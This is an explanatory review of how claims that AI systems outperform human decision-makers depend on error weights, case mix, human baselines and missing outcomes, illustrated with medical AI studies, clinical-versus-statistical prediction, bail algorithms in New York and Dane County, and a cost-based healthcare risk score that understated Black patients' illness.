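# Does an AI system outperform human decision-makers? How the answer depends on the objective, the setting and the data

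## What it means to say that an AI decides better than people

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make or recommend decisions that only people used to make, such as whether to detain a defendant before trial, which patient to test for a disease, or when a car should brake. Researchers and companies often report that such a system does better than the judges, doctors or drivers it might replace. The result depends on how the evaluator defines "better", which cases they include, and which people they compare the system with. Social scientists have made such comparisons since the 1920s, when they compared human judgment with points added up on paper.

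*Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of AI in the courts, separates three questions: whether a tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than a human, and whether a human decides better with its help. A claim that an AI outperforms people addresses only the second question. A tool can predict well but less well than people do, and a tool that predicts better than people changes nothing if judges ignore its advice. Dyevre finds that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

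### The parts of the claim

The claim that an AI decides better than people has a definite meaning only once someone has specified five things. The decision is a choice among actions, such as ordering a test or sending the patient home. The objective is what the decision is for, with a weight on each kind of good or bad result. The setting covers which cases come up, what information, tools and time each side has, and whether the decisions are real or simulated. The human baseline is the measured performance of the people compared with the AI, and a panel of trainees without the patient's chart will set a lower baseline than specialists who have it. The recorded outcome is what the evaluator looks up afterwards to see who was right. This outcome can be missing for some cases, since nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have fled if released. Statisticians use the term selective labels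 for outcomes that exist only where a human decided one way.

People often confuse the objective with the metric, which is the number an evaluator computes, such as the percentage of correct answers. A hospital's objective might be to treat sick patients and spare healthy ones a needless procedure. The percentage of correct answers tracks that objective only if missing a sick patient does as much harm as treating a healthy one. Even a metric that weighs these errors sensibly can measure the wrong thing if it relies on a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters, such as medical spending in place of illness.

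### Misses, false alarms and their weights

For a yes-or-no decision there are two ways to go wrong. A miss is a failure to act when the case needed action, and a false alarm is action when it did not. Let ℓ, the loss ratio, be the harm of one false alarm divided by the harm of one miss. The loss of a decision-maker is then

R(ℓ) = misses + ℓ × false alarms,

and dividing by the number of cases gives the average loss per case. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, score judges and algorithms with a quantity of this form. When ℓ = 1 it is simply the rate of error.

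An invented example shows how much the comparison depends on ℓ. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 cases need action. The human misses 40 of the 100 and raises 100 false alarms among the other 900. The AI misses 25 but raises 160 false alarms. A second AI, discussed below, misses 25 and raises 90 false alarms.

| | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Loss at ℓ = 0.1 | Loss at ℓ = 0.25 | Loss at ℓ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
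| Human | 40 | 100 | 86.0% | 50 | 65 | 140 |
| AI | 25 | 160 | 81.5% | 41 | 65 | 185 |
| Second AI | 25 | 90 | 88.5% | 34 | 47.5 | 115 |

On accuracy the human beats the first AI, 86.0% to 81.5%. But suppose a miss is a cancer left to grow and a false alarm is a second scan, so that ten false alarms do as much harm as one miss. Then ℓ = 0.1, and the AI wins with a loss of 41 against 50. The AI prevents 15 misses at the price of 60 extra false alarms, or four false alarms per miss prevented, so the two sides tie when four false alarms do exactly as much harm as one miss. That is the break-even ratio:

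(40 − 25) ÷ (160 − 100) = 0.25.

Below 0.25 the AI is better and above it the human is. Neither side's decisions have changed anywhere along the way.

Accuracy is just the case ℓ = 1, and whoever reports it has chosen that weight, knowingly or not. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) points out that in criminal sentencing this choice equates a wrongful imprisonment with a wrongful release. In prostate cancer screening, a miss may lead to death and a false alarm to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction, and few patients would consider those equally bad. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of them, a large machine-learning meeting and one on the fairness of algorithms. At the third, on health, researchers favoured measures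 of ranking.

Accuracy also depends on the case mix, meaning the kinds of cases in the test and how often each occurs. If 500 of the 1,000 cases in the example needed action instead of 100, and each side's error rates stayed the same, the human would miss 200 and raise about 56 false alarms, while the AI would miss 125 and raise about 89. Accuracy would be 74.4% for the human and 78.6% for the AI, reversing their order, and the break-even ratio would rise from 0.25 to 2.25. A test set in which half the patients are ill can therefore make a system look better than doctors when the same metric would put the doctors ahead in a clinic where one in ten is ill.

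The value of ℓ is a judgement about harm that no dataset contains, and patients, doctors and insurers may disagree on it. The break-even ratio is useful because they then only have to agree on whether a false alarm does more or less than a quarter of the harm of a miss, rather than on an exact figure.

### When the weights drop out

Sometimes one side is better however the errors are weighted. The second AI in the table misses fewer cases than the human and raises fewer false alarms, so its loss of 25 + 90ℓ is smaller than the human's 40 + 100ℓ for any weight ℓ. One side dominates the other when it is at least as good on every error that counts and better on at least one. Anyone who disputes a claim of dominance has to challenge something other than the weights, such as the cases, the baseline or the recorded outcome.

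*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) recounts a practical example of dominance. In Denver in 1974, the police wanted a new bullet with more power to stop an attacker, and civil-liberties groups feared worse injuries. Both camps argued for or against particular bullets. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, instead asked policymakers what a bullet ought to achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those points. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the points equally. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the one in use and was also less likely to injure, and the city adopted it. Dawes adds in a footnote that only eight bullets were on the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option dominates, so any weighting would have picked one of the eight. The old bullet could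 be rejected without weights, which were needed only to choose among those eight.

A fixed quota can also remove the need to weight misses against false alarms. In the example, the human acts on 160 cases and the first AI on 235, so much of the AI's advantage in misses may come from acting more often. If a hospital has exactly 160 beds and both sides must fill them, each additional sick patient who gets a bed replaces a healthy one, so the side with fewer misses also has fewer false alarms. Flores and colleagues therefore treat rationed decisions separately from those in which each case stands alone, and use different metrics for them.

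### A curve against a point

Most AI systems produce a score for each case, often a probability, and somebody must then choose the threshold above which the system acts. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) separates these steps. The developer picks a loss function, the penalty the model is trained to minimize, and a separate rule later turns the model's prediction into a decision. If the scores are calibrated probabilities, ℓ determines the right threshold. Count the harm of a miss as 1 and that of a false alarm as ℓ. For a case with probability p of needing action, the expected harm is (1 − p)ℓ if the system acts and p if it doesn't, so acting is better when p exceeds ℓ/(1 + ℓ). That threshold is 50% when ℓ = 1 and about 9% when ℓ = 0.1.

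Lowering the threshold catches more of the cases that need action but also wrongly flags more of the others. Plotting the first rate against the second at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A doctor who answers only yes or no has one pair of rates, which is a single point on the plot. The human in the example catches 60% of the cases that need action and wrongly flags 11% of the others. The first AI, at its present threshold, catches 75% and wrongly flags 18%.

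The table may have been unfair to that AI because it shows the AI's errors at only one threshold, which isn't enough to tell how the AI would compare with the human at a higher one. If a higher threshold gave the AI 35 misses and 95 false alarms, the same model would dominate the human it had lost to on accuracy. If it gave 45 misses and 100 false alarms, the human would dominate that version, and the AI would be worth using only where misses weigh heavily.

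People can also change how they trade missed cases against false alarms. A dermatologist who is told that missing a melanoma is worse than doing a needless biopsy can biopsy more readily. *Docs are ROCs* (Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, 2020) treats a group of doctors as points scattered along a curve according to how cautious or aggressive each one is. This exposes the common error of averaging their results. Because the curve is bowed, the average of a cautious doctor and an aggressive one falls inside it, so the "average doctor" is worse than either. The paper cites a review in which at least 70% of publications comparing people with medical AI reported such averages.

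Oakden-Rayner and Palmer's main example is a well-known test of an AI against 22 dermatologists who had to decide which skin lesions needed a biopsy. The usual summary of a ROC curve is the area under it, where 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. The AI's area was 0.94. When Oakden-Rayner and Palmer fitted a curve through the dermatologists' points, its area was 0.97, with a 95% interval from 0.96 to 0.98. This is good evidence that averaging the dermatologists' results had made them look worse, but only weak evidence that they were better than the AI, because the points were read by eye from a published chart and the area includes thresholds at which no dermatologist works. In a study of pneumonia on chest X-rays, with only four radiologists, the AI's area was 0.77 and the radiologists' was 0.73, but the radiologists' interval of 0.66 to 0.83 was too wide to support the reported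 win for the AI.

A person's performance appears as a single point on an ROC plot partly because researchers ask for a yes-or-no answer. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) plots a full curve, with an area under it of 0.934, for one radiologist who had scored mammograms on a fine scale. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer are wary of using such scores for tasks where clinics want a yes or no, because doctors have no experience of giving them and the test no longer resembles their work.

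### Clinical against statistical prediction

In the oldest study in this line, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted how Illinois prisoners would do on parole by counting how many of 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and work history, were in each man's favour. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) compares this tally with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists. When the prediction was success, the tally was correct about 86% of the time and the psychiatrists about 85% and 80%. When the prediction was failure, the tally was correct about 51% of the time and the psychiatrists about 30% and 51%, so neither psychiatrist beat the tally on either count. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) instead reports that the study had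 three psychiatrists, who were slightly better than the tally at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. On Recht's account, the relative weight given to the two kinds of error hardly affects which method is better, while on Grove and Meehl's someone would have to decide how bad it is to keep a man in prison who would have gone straight. The percentages also do not describe quite the same cases, because the psychiatrists left many men undecided while the tally covered everyone.

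In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl drew on such scattered results to ask a more general question, whether a clinician's judgment or a formula predicts better when both use the same facts about a person and the same short list of possible outcomes. He had about 20 studies, and by Grove and Meehl's later count, the formula predicted at least as well as the clinicians in every one.

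Dawes then showed that a formula can beat human judges without being a good one. In a study of graduate students at the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the ratings that faculty later gave the students, though the committee's figure rests on only 23 of the 111 students. A formula that gave equal weight to test score, grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.48. Equal weights beat the average human judge in all five datasets that Dawes compares. Dawes suggests that people, especially experts, are good at knowing what to look for but poor at adding it up. Doctors who examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease gave overall severity ratings that had practically no relation to how long the patients lived. But when a regression combined the features that the same doctors had coded from the biopsies, it did predict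 survival.

The largest count came two decades later, when *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical methods about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical method was substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and the clinicians in 6% to 16%. Grove and Meehl report one version of the tally: of 136 studies, 64 favoured the mechanical method, 64 were close to a tie and 8 favoured the clinicians. They counted a study as favouring one side if the gap was about the size of 60% correct against 50%. They also checked whether the eight exceptions had anything in common that might point to a field where clinicians excel, and found nothing.

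These comparisons fix the information and the criterion in advance, and Recht argues that this nearly determines the winner. Among people with identical recorded data, some fraction went on to have the outcome in question. If a judge must score every prediction by a fixed rule and then average the scores, the best prediction for everyone in that group depends only on the fraction and the scoring rule. A clinician who treats two members of the group differently can improve on it only by using something outside the record. Recht calls this metrical determinism. Meehl had already described the exception, using the example of a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. A clinician would notice the leg, which would not appear in an actuarial table. Meehl's response was that we should then count how often clinicians are right when they claim to have spotted a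 broken leg.

The proof behind Recht's point concerns the best rule in hindsight, so it doesn't guarantee that a rule written beforehand will beat a clinician. Burgess's tally and Dawes's equal weights did well even though they were crude. Grove and Meehl also say that in most of the 136 studies the clinicians had all the information the formula had, and more. On the studies' own terms, then, the finding is a real discovery about people.

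The objection has force when it is aimed at the frame. Meehl kept to questions with a few possible answers and thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended ones. Recht adds that doctors and judges often weigh benefits that the score leaves out. Those benefits would be omitted payoffs, goals that the decision-maker pursues but the comparison does not measure. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) similarly argues that studies that give both sides the same patient data and score point predictions of illness do not show that doctors should have to follow guidelines. The threshold arithmetic shows why. At ℓ = 0.1, a doctor should treat a patient who has a 20% chance of being ill, even though "not ill" is the forecast most likely to be correct.

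Critics raised a version of this objection with Dawes at the time, saying that there must surely be a cost function for misclassifying patients. Dawes answered that they had not produced one, and that an objection which names no alternative "amounts to nothing at all". His demand is fair, and critics could meet it by giving a break-even ratio. But it also applies to researchers who report only a correlation or a hit rate, since they have not produced a cost function either.

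### What an experiment must tell its participants

People who score lower than an AI system have not necessarily decided badly. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that a study can show bad decisions only if a perfectly rational person, given only what the participants got, could have worked out the best choice. The experimenter must therefore tell participants the possible states of the world, the available actions, how the result will be scored, and enough about how the information relates to those states to estimate their probabilities. Otherwise participants have to guess what the researchers want, and a low score may show only that their guess differed from what the researchers had in mind.

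Hullman and colleagues would also score a choice against the forecast rather than the outcome, so someone who takes an umbrella when rain is likely has chosen well even if the day stays dry. In their hypothetical study of flight booking, a participant gains $0.50 by booking a flight that leaves on time and loses $1 by booking one that is late. Declining loses $0.50 if the flight is on time and earns $0.80 if it is late. With those payoffs, booking makes sense only if the chance of delay is below about 36%. If the two errors cost the same, the cut-off is 50%. Declining a flight with a 40% chance of delay is therefore correct under the first rule and a mistake under the second, and a participant who never learned the rule can hardly be blamed for choosing wrongly.

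Few experiments fully specify the decision problem. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of people making decisions with AI help. Their framework applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions. Only ten gave participants enough information to find the best answer in at least one version of the experiment, and three of those ten did so in only some versions. Only seven used the same scoring rule to reward participants as to judge them. When a study does specify the problem, researchers can ask whether the loss arose in what people believed beforehand, how they read the display, how they revised their beliefs, or the final choice.

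Hullman and colleagues accept that a well-run randomised experiment can still show that people with an AI's advice scored higher than people without it. But if nobody told the participants the scoring rule, the experiment cannot show that those without advice were deciding badly. The same limit applies when an AI is compared with doctors. A hospital that cares only about results may be content to know which side had the lower loss. But if developers tuned the AI to a scoring rule that the doctors never saw, part of the gap may come from the difference in instructions, and the easiest way to find out is to tell the doctors the rule and run the test again.

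## Bail decisions: judges and risk algorithms

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant may go home until trial, and on what terms. The decision depends largely on a forecast of whether the person will return to court and avoid committing crimes in the meantime. Courts make a huge number of these forecasts and often learn the outcomes within months, so bail is a natural place to test algorithms against people. However, courts observe these outcomes only for the defendants they release.

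### The New York simulation

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) makes the best-known case for the algorithm. The study used records of about 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and trained a model on defendants whom judges had released. The model used gradient-boosted decision trees, which add together many small sets of yes-or-no rules, each fitted to the errors of the previous ones. Its inputs were the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. It predicted whether the defendant would miss a court date, because New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight.

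Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated a rule that ranks defendants by predicted risk and jails the riskiest first. With the number of people jailed held at the judges' level, crime (the paper's shorthand for a missed court date, the outcome the model predicts) fell by up to 24.7%; with crime held at the judges' level, the number of people in jail fell by up to 41.9%. A city could use the improved ranking to get either reduction or any mixture of the two. Neither figure depends on the loss ratio ℓ, because each simulation holds one side of the trade-off fixed, much as the fixed number of hospital beds did in the earlier example.

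The simulation requires an estimate of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which nobody observed. The simplest approach is to assume they would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. This assumption can fail because judges also see things that aren't in the record, such as whether a defendant arrives with his employer or threatens a witness in the corridor. If judges use such information well, the defendants they jail are riskier than released defendants with the same records, and an algorithm that releases them will cause more missed court dates than the simulation predicts. This is called the selective labels problem, and collecting more records of the same kind would not solve it.

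### Using lenient judges to fill the gap

Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that some judges release many more people than others, and that defendants are assigned to judges almost at random. In an invented example, a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 defendants, and chance has made the two groups alike. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss court. Suppose the algorithm then jails the ten of the lenient judge's 90 with the highest predicted risk, and seven of those ten were among the 18 who missed court. That leaves 80 people free, of whom 11 miss court. The algorithm matches the strict judge's release rate with three fewer people missing court, and every outcome is on record because the lenient judge released all 90.

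This comparison is much more convincing than the simple simulation, but it tests only whether the algorithm can help make a lenient judge stricter. It gives no information about defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed, so it cannot support the whole of the 41.9% reduction in jailing, which requires releasing people whom judges detained. It also assumes that lenient and strict judges are about equally good at using what they see in court. If lenient judges are unusually good at spotting dangerous defendants with clean files, the 90 people they release will be safer than their records suggest, and the algorithm will start with a lower-risk group than a typical judge would have released.

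Comparing a judge with an algorithm at the same release rate helps to interpret the judge's overrides. If a judge overrides the algorithm only to release more people, the defendants she releases will misbehave at the same rate as those the algorithm would release. Her defendants' misconduct rate will be lower if she has noticed something real, and higher if she only thinks she has. In their study of overrides, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measure the misconduct rate among released defendants. The test is a version of Meehl's proposal to count how often clinicians are right when they claim to have spotted a "broken leg", meaning a decisive fact that the formula leaves out.

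### Goals that the model leaves out

An algorithm that reduced missed court dates while jailing the same number of people would not necessarily make better bail decisions, because judges may have other concerns too. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the problem of omitted payoffs. For example, a judge who releases someone likely to miss court and jails someone more likely to appear may have predicted their behavior wrongly, or may have believed that the second person was violent.

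The researchers therefore checked the goals they could measure. Judges might care most about violent crime, but the rule did not reduce missed court dates by releasing more dangerous people. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime. Judges might also care about racial disparities in jail, and the researchers found that the rule could deliver its gains while reducing those disparities. On these goals the algorithm comes close to dominance, since it does better on the target without doing worse on the others.

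The checks can't cover goals that no one recorded. A judge may release a mother because her children have nobody else to care for them, or a man because he would lose his job after three days in a cell. The comparison also treats every jailing as equally harmful, so jailing one defendant in place of another appears to add no harm, even if the second has far more to lose. Such goals could explain the algorithm's advantage only if judges were releasing high-risk defendants largely because those defendants had unusually strong reasons to be free. That is possible, but anyone who raises the objection should say what those reasons are and how strong they are, as Dawes demanded of his critics.

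### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial avoids some of these assumptions. Ben-Michael and colleagues ran one in Dane County, Wisconsin, and published an analysis of its interim data in September 2025. At a defendant's first hearing, a judge there chooses between a signature bond, which lets the person go without paying anything, and cash bail, which requires a deposit with the court. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring tool that predicts failure to appear in court, new criminal activity and new violent criminal activity.

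The PSA is much simpler than the New York model. It uses nine factors covering the defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or gender. It scores the risk of missing a court date and the risk of new crime on six-level scales, and it gives a yes-or-no flag for the risk of violence. A fixed formula then combines these with other information, such as the county's resources and how much risk it will tolerate, to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues compare the judge's decisions with this final recommendation, so they test a local policy on how strict to be as well as the PSA's predictions.

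For a random half of hearings the judge received the PSA's output, and for the rest the judge decided without it. The analysis covers 1,891 first-arrest cases, around 40% of those in the trial. These counts from Ben-Michael and colleagues show what the judge did and what the PSA recommended:

| | PSA recommends signature bond | PSA recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without PSA: signature bond | 510 | 195 |
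| Judge without PSA: cash bail | 89 | 149 |
| Judge with PSA: signature bond | 543 | 162 |
| Judge with PSA: cash bail | 70 | 173 |

The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of all cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. Seeing the PSA's recommendation reduced the judge's disagreement with it from 30% of cases to 24%. The judge's overall use of cash bail hardly changed, at 25.2% without the PSA and 25.6% with it, because the judge imposed it less often on people the PSA rated as safe and more often on people it rated as risky.

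Whether a defendant is jailed depends on more than whether the judge requires cash bail. Some defendants pay and go home, while others receive a signature bond but stay in jail because another authority, such as immigration, has asked for them to be held. *Triage Score* (2026), which uses a separate randomised trial of the PSA in Utah, similarly notes that "release" there refers to the judge's decision, which may differ from what happens to the defendant. A false alarm in Dane County is therefore an unnecessary demand for money, and its effect can range from an unwelcome bill to weeks in jail.

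### Why the trial can compare the judge with and without the score

In this trial, a miss is a signature bond given to someone who is then arrested for a new crime, and a false alarm is cash bail given to someone who would not have been arrested for one on a signature bond. Researchers can count the misses but not the false alarms, because they never see what people given cash bail would have done without it.

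Randomisation still makes it possible to estimate the difference in false alarms between the two groups. A defendant is harmless, in this sense, if they would not be rearrested on a signature bond. Because chance alone decided which cases came with a PSA score, both groups should have the same share of harmless defendants, apart from sampling error. Every harmless defendant gets either a signature bond or cash bail, and giving them cash bail is a false alarm. So if the judge gives signature bonds to ten more harmless defendants in one group, that group must have ten fewer false alarms.

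Suppose, with invented figures, that each group has 1,000 cases. Without the score, the judge gives 700 signature bonds, and 150 of those people are rearrested while 550 are not. With the score, the judge gives 715, and 155 are rearrested while 560 are not. The score has added five misses and removed ten false alarms, although nobody knows how many false alarms there were to start with. In general,

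change in loss = change in misses − ℓ × change in harmless people given signature bonds.

In the example this is 5 − 10ℓ, so the score helps if ℓ is above 0.5 and hurts if it is below.

The argument needs two conditions besides random assignment. First, the score must affect defendants only through the judge's decision. This condition would fail if a judge told someone that a computer had rated them as dangerous and this changed how they behaved. Second, scores shown in earlier cases must not influence later decisions, so Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests. The second condition is more doubtful, because a judge who has seen hundreds of scores may start to assess risk the way the PSA does even when no score is provided. That would make the two groups more alike and hide part of any effect.

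Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the PSA did not significantly change misses, false alarms or the overall error rate. The estimated effects were close to zero and fairly precise. The researchers also looked at overrides. Among cases in which the PSA recommended cash bail, for instance, they found no clear sign that seeing the recommendation made the judge better at picking out the people who could safely have a signature bond. These results fit the wider literature, in which Dyevre finds modest effects at most and calls for more research on how judges decide with noisy information.

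### Why it can only bound the algorithm alone

The PSA never decided a case by itself, so it is harder to compare with the judge. The two make the same errors wherever they agree, so only the cases where they disagree matter for the comparison. There were 284 such cases in the group without scores, and they were of two kinds.

In 195 cases the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, and the outcomes are on record. Each person who was rearrested is a miss that the PSA would have avoided, and each person who was not is a false alarm that it would have added. In the remaining 89 cases the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge set cash bail. No one knows how many of those 89 people would have been rearrested on a signature bond. It could be all of them, in which case the judge was right every time, or none.

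Ben-Michael and colleagues do not guess. They work out the result at both extremes and report the range between them. Let k be the number of the 195 who were rearrested, and u the unknown number of the 89 who would have been. Replacing the judge with the PSA changes the number of misses by u − k. It changes the number of false alarms by (195 − k) − (89 − u), which is 106 − k + u. The change in loss is therefore

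(u − k) + ℓ × (106 − k + u).

Suppose that k were 60, a figure invented for illustration. If none of the 89 would have been rearrested, the PSA has 60 fewer misses and 46 more false alarms than the judge, so it does better when ℓ is below 1.3. If all 89 would have been rearrested, the PSA has 29 more misses and 135 more false alarms, so it does worse than the judge whatever the weights. Above 1.3, the judge is better in either case. Below 1.3, which one is better depends on u, which the trial did not observe.

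The actual calculation narrows this range using data from the other half of the trial. Among the people the PSA would have released, only 70 got cash bail when the judge saw the PSA, compared with 89 when the judge did not, so more of their outcomes could be observed. Since the two halves contain similar defendants, the outcomes in one limit what could have happened in the other. The range still widens as the judge and the algorithm disagree more about whom to release. Statisticians call this approach partial identification. Ben-Michael and colleagues relate it to earlier work by Rambachan and colleagues, who put bounds on how well an algorithm predicts, whereas the Dane County bounds are on the difference between an algorithm and a judge.

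The method also works for algorithms that were not used in the trial. Researchers can take any rule that turns a defendant's file into a recommendation, apply it to the old cases and calculate the bounds.

### Which loss ratios favour the judge

The clearest finding is that the PSA alone would have produced substantially more false alarms than the judge. The difference in misses was generally not statistically significant. Ben-Michael and colleagues then tested every loss ratio from 0.01 to 100 to see which side the evidence favoured. The published article gives the result for new crime of any kind, and the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives the other two outcomes:

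| Outcome | Judge preferred | Evidence leaves it open | PSA preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | ℓ of 1.63 or more | ℓ below 1.63 | Never |
| Any new crime | ℓ of 1.78 or more | ℓ below 1.78 | Never |
| New violent crime | ℓ of 0.35 or more | ℓ below 0.35 | Never |

When the outcome is any new crime, the evidence favours the judge only if an unnecessary demand for cash bail does at least 1.78 times as much harm as a new arrest. If the two are equally bad, the evidence does not show whether the judge or the algorithm does better. The abstract reports more generally that replacing the judge with an algorithm gives worse classification performance, and the article's discussion of the figure puts the judge ahead when the two errors are "about the same". That is too strong for this outcome. The concluding section says more carefully that the PSA "may underperform".

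The threshold for violent crime looks much better for the judge because only about 5% of cases led to a new violent crime, so nearly all the extra cash bail the PSA would have imposed was unnecessary by this standard. But the right value of ℓ is also lower, because a violent crime is much worse than a missed court date. Someone who thinks a violent crime does ten times as much harm as unnecessary cash bail has an ℓ of 0.1, which falls in the undecided range.

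"Never" in the last column means that no loss ratio in the tested range gives the PSA a demonstrable advantage, which is a weaker finding than that the judge is better at every ratio. The method makes an advantage for the algorithm very hard to establish. In the simple version of the bounds above, the PSA is sure to have fewer misses only if k is greater than 89, because all 89 of the people with unknown outcomes might have been rearrested. For k to be that high, more than 45% of the people whom the judge released against the PSA's advice would have to be rearrested, but the rate across the trial was 25%. A moderately better algorithm could fail this test just as the PSA did.

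The results also differ between groups of defendants. Those for non-white and male defendants resemble the overall result, and the PSA's total error rate for non-white defendants was significantly higher than the judge's. For white and female defendants, the evidence on missed court dates and on new crime of any kind did not show whether the PSA or the judge did better, whatever the loss ratio. For new violent crime, the evidence favoured the judge in these groups too when ℓ was high enough.

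Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for ways to combine the two, with one rule for when to show the PSA to the judge and another for when the judge should simply follow it. Both rules selected only defendants who had fairly high scores for missed court dates and new crime and a flag for violence. The gains were tiny. Showing the PSA only in those cases would reduce the error rate by about one case in 100. The second rule kept the judge's decision by default and replaced it only where this would reduce the loss even in the worst case. A county that followed the algorithm by default and asked when a judge should step in might get a different rule from the same data.

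### A language model as the judge

Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the same defendants' files to Llama 3, an open large language model from Meta, to show that the method works for an algorithm from outside the trial. They told the model that it was a judge in Dane County, listed 12 characteristics of the defendant, and asked for a yes-or-no decision followed by an explanation. The model's decisions were harsher than the human judge's, with substantially more false alarms overall and in every subgroup. The difference in misses was generally not significant. They do not report the range of loss ratios over which the judge outperforms the model.

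This is good evidence against using that model with that prompt, but not much evidence about language models in general. Llama 3 dates from 2024 and is well behind current systems. The prompt also left the objective vague. The model was to release the defendant if the risk of unnecessary incarceration was "too high", and to set cash bail if the risks of flight or crime were "too high", with no guidance on how to weigh one against the other. Hullman and colleagues made the same criticism of experiments on people. A model that sets bail too often under these instructions may predict badly, or it may predict well but use a lower loss ratio than the evaluators intended. Asking it for probabilities and then applying a range of thresholds would help distinguish these two explanations.

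### How both studies can be right

One study finds large gains from replacing judges and the other finds none, but the studies differ in so many ways that both can be correct.

The most important difference is how strict the algorithm was allowed to be. Kleinberg and colleagues let theirs jail exactly as many people as the judges did, so any advantage had to come from choosing better whom to jail. The Dane County comparison used the PSA's existing cut-off, which led to a cash bail recommendation in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed cash bail in 25%. An algorithm that recommends cash bail so much more often will usually produce more false positives, even if it ranks defendants well. The trial therefore shows that the county would be unwise to adopt the PSA's recommendations as they stand if it cares enough about unnecessary cash bail, but not that the judge is better at telling risky defendants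 from safe ones. A fairer test of that would raise the PSA's cut-off until it recommended cash bail in 25% of cases and then recalculate the bounds, which the method allows.

The algorithms also differed. Kleinberg and colleagues fitted a flexible model to several hundred thousand local cases. The PSA uses a short list of factors and was designed for many places, and the formula that turns its scores into a recommendation includes a county's choices about risk. A failure of the PSA is therefore weak evidence against Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

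The New York and Dane County studies also differ in the courts and decisions they cover. New York's judges varied widely in leniency, which left a lot of room for a consistent rule to improve on their decisions in the simulation. The Dane County data come from one much smaller court, where decisions may already have been more consistent. The New York model predicted missed court dates, and the simulated choice was between jail and release. The main Dane County result concerns new crime, and the choice was between cash bail and a signature bond.

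The New York simulation fills in missing outcomes, with support from the lenient judges' cases, and finds large, definite gains. The Dane County analysis instead allows missing outcomes to take any value, so it often reaches no conclusion. Applying the Dane County approach to New York might well leave much of the gain unproven, and applying the New York approach to Dane County might produce a winner at ℓ = 1. Both approaches are defensible. An official deciding whether to fund a trial can reasonably act on the New York estimate, but one deciding whether to remove judges from the process should want stronger evidence.

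Both studies also judge whether a decision was correct by what the defendant would do if released. This is a weakness because some people would pay cash bail, go free and be rearrested anyway. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this and describe an alternative that sorts defendants into three groups: those who would offend only if released without bail, those who would offend either way, and those who would not offend at all. Cash bail prevents a crime only in the first group. A score that predicts risk perfectly would still recommend bail for the second, so better predictions do not necessarily lead to better decisions. Sorting people this way requires stronger assumptions, because nobody can observe the same defendant both with and without bail.

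## Choosing patients for care and tests: what the algorithm was told to predict

The bail algorithms predicted events that courts care about, such as missed court dates. Hospitals in the United States, however, have relied on software that predicts patients' future medical bills to decide which patients need extra care. Such a system can predict bills more accurately than any alternative and still pick the wrong patients. Two studies, one of care programmes and one of emergency rooms, show how much a comparison with doctors depends on a model's target, the outcome it is trained to predict.

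### Predicting bills to find the sick

Many American health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who would benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year.

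The software predicted a patient's total medical spending for the next year from one year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. Patients whose predicted spending was above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling their patients who were above the 55th.

Spending understates illness in people who get less care than they need. Two patients with equally bad diabetes will have different medical bills if one sees a specialist every few months and the other can't get time off work, lives far from a clinic or distrusts doctors. Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured. They found that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less when the specific illnesses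 were also the same. Black patients' costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis.

A model that predicts spending correctly will therefore give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick white patient. At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure and worse-controlled diabetes than white patients with the same score. The difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

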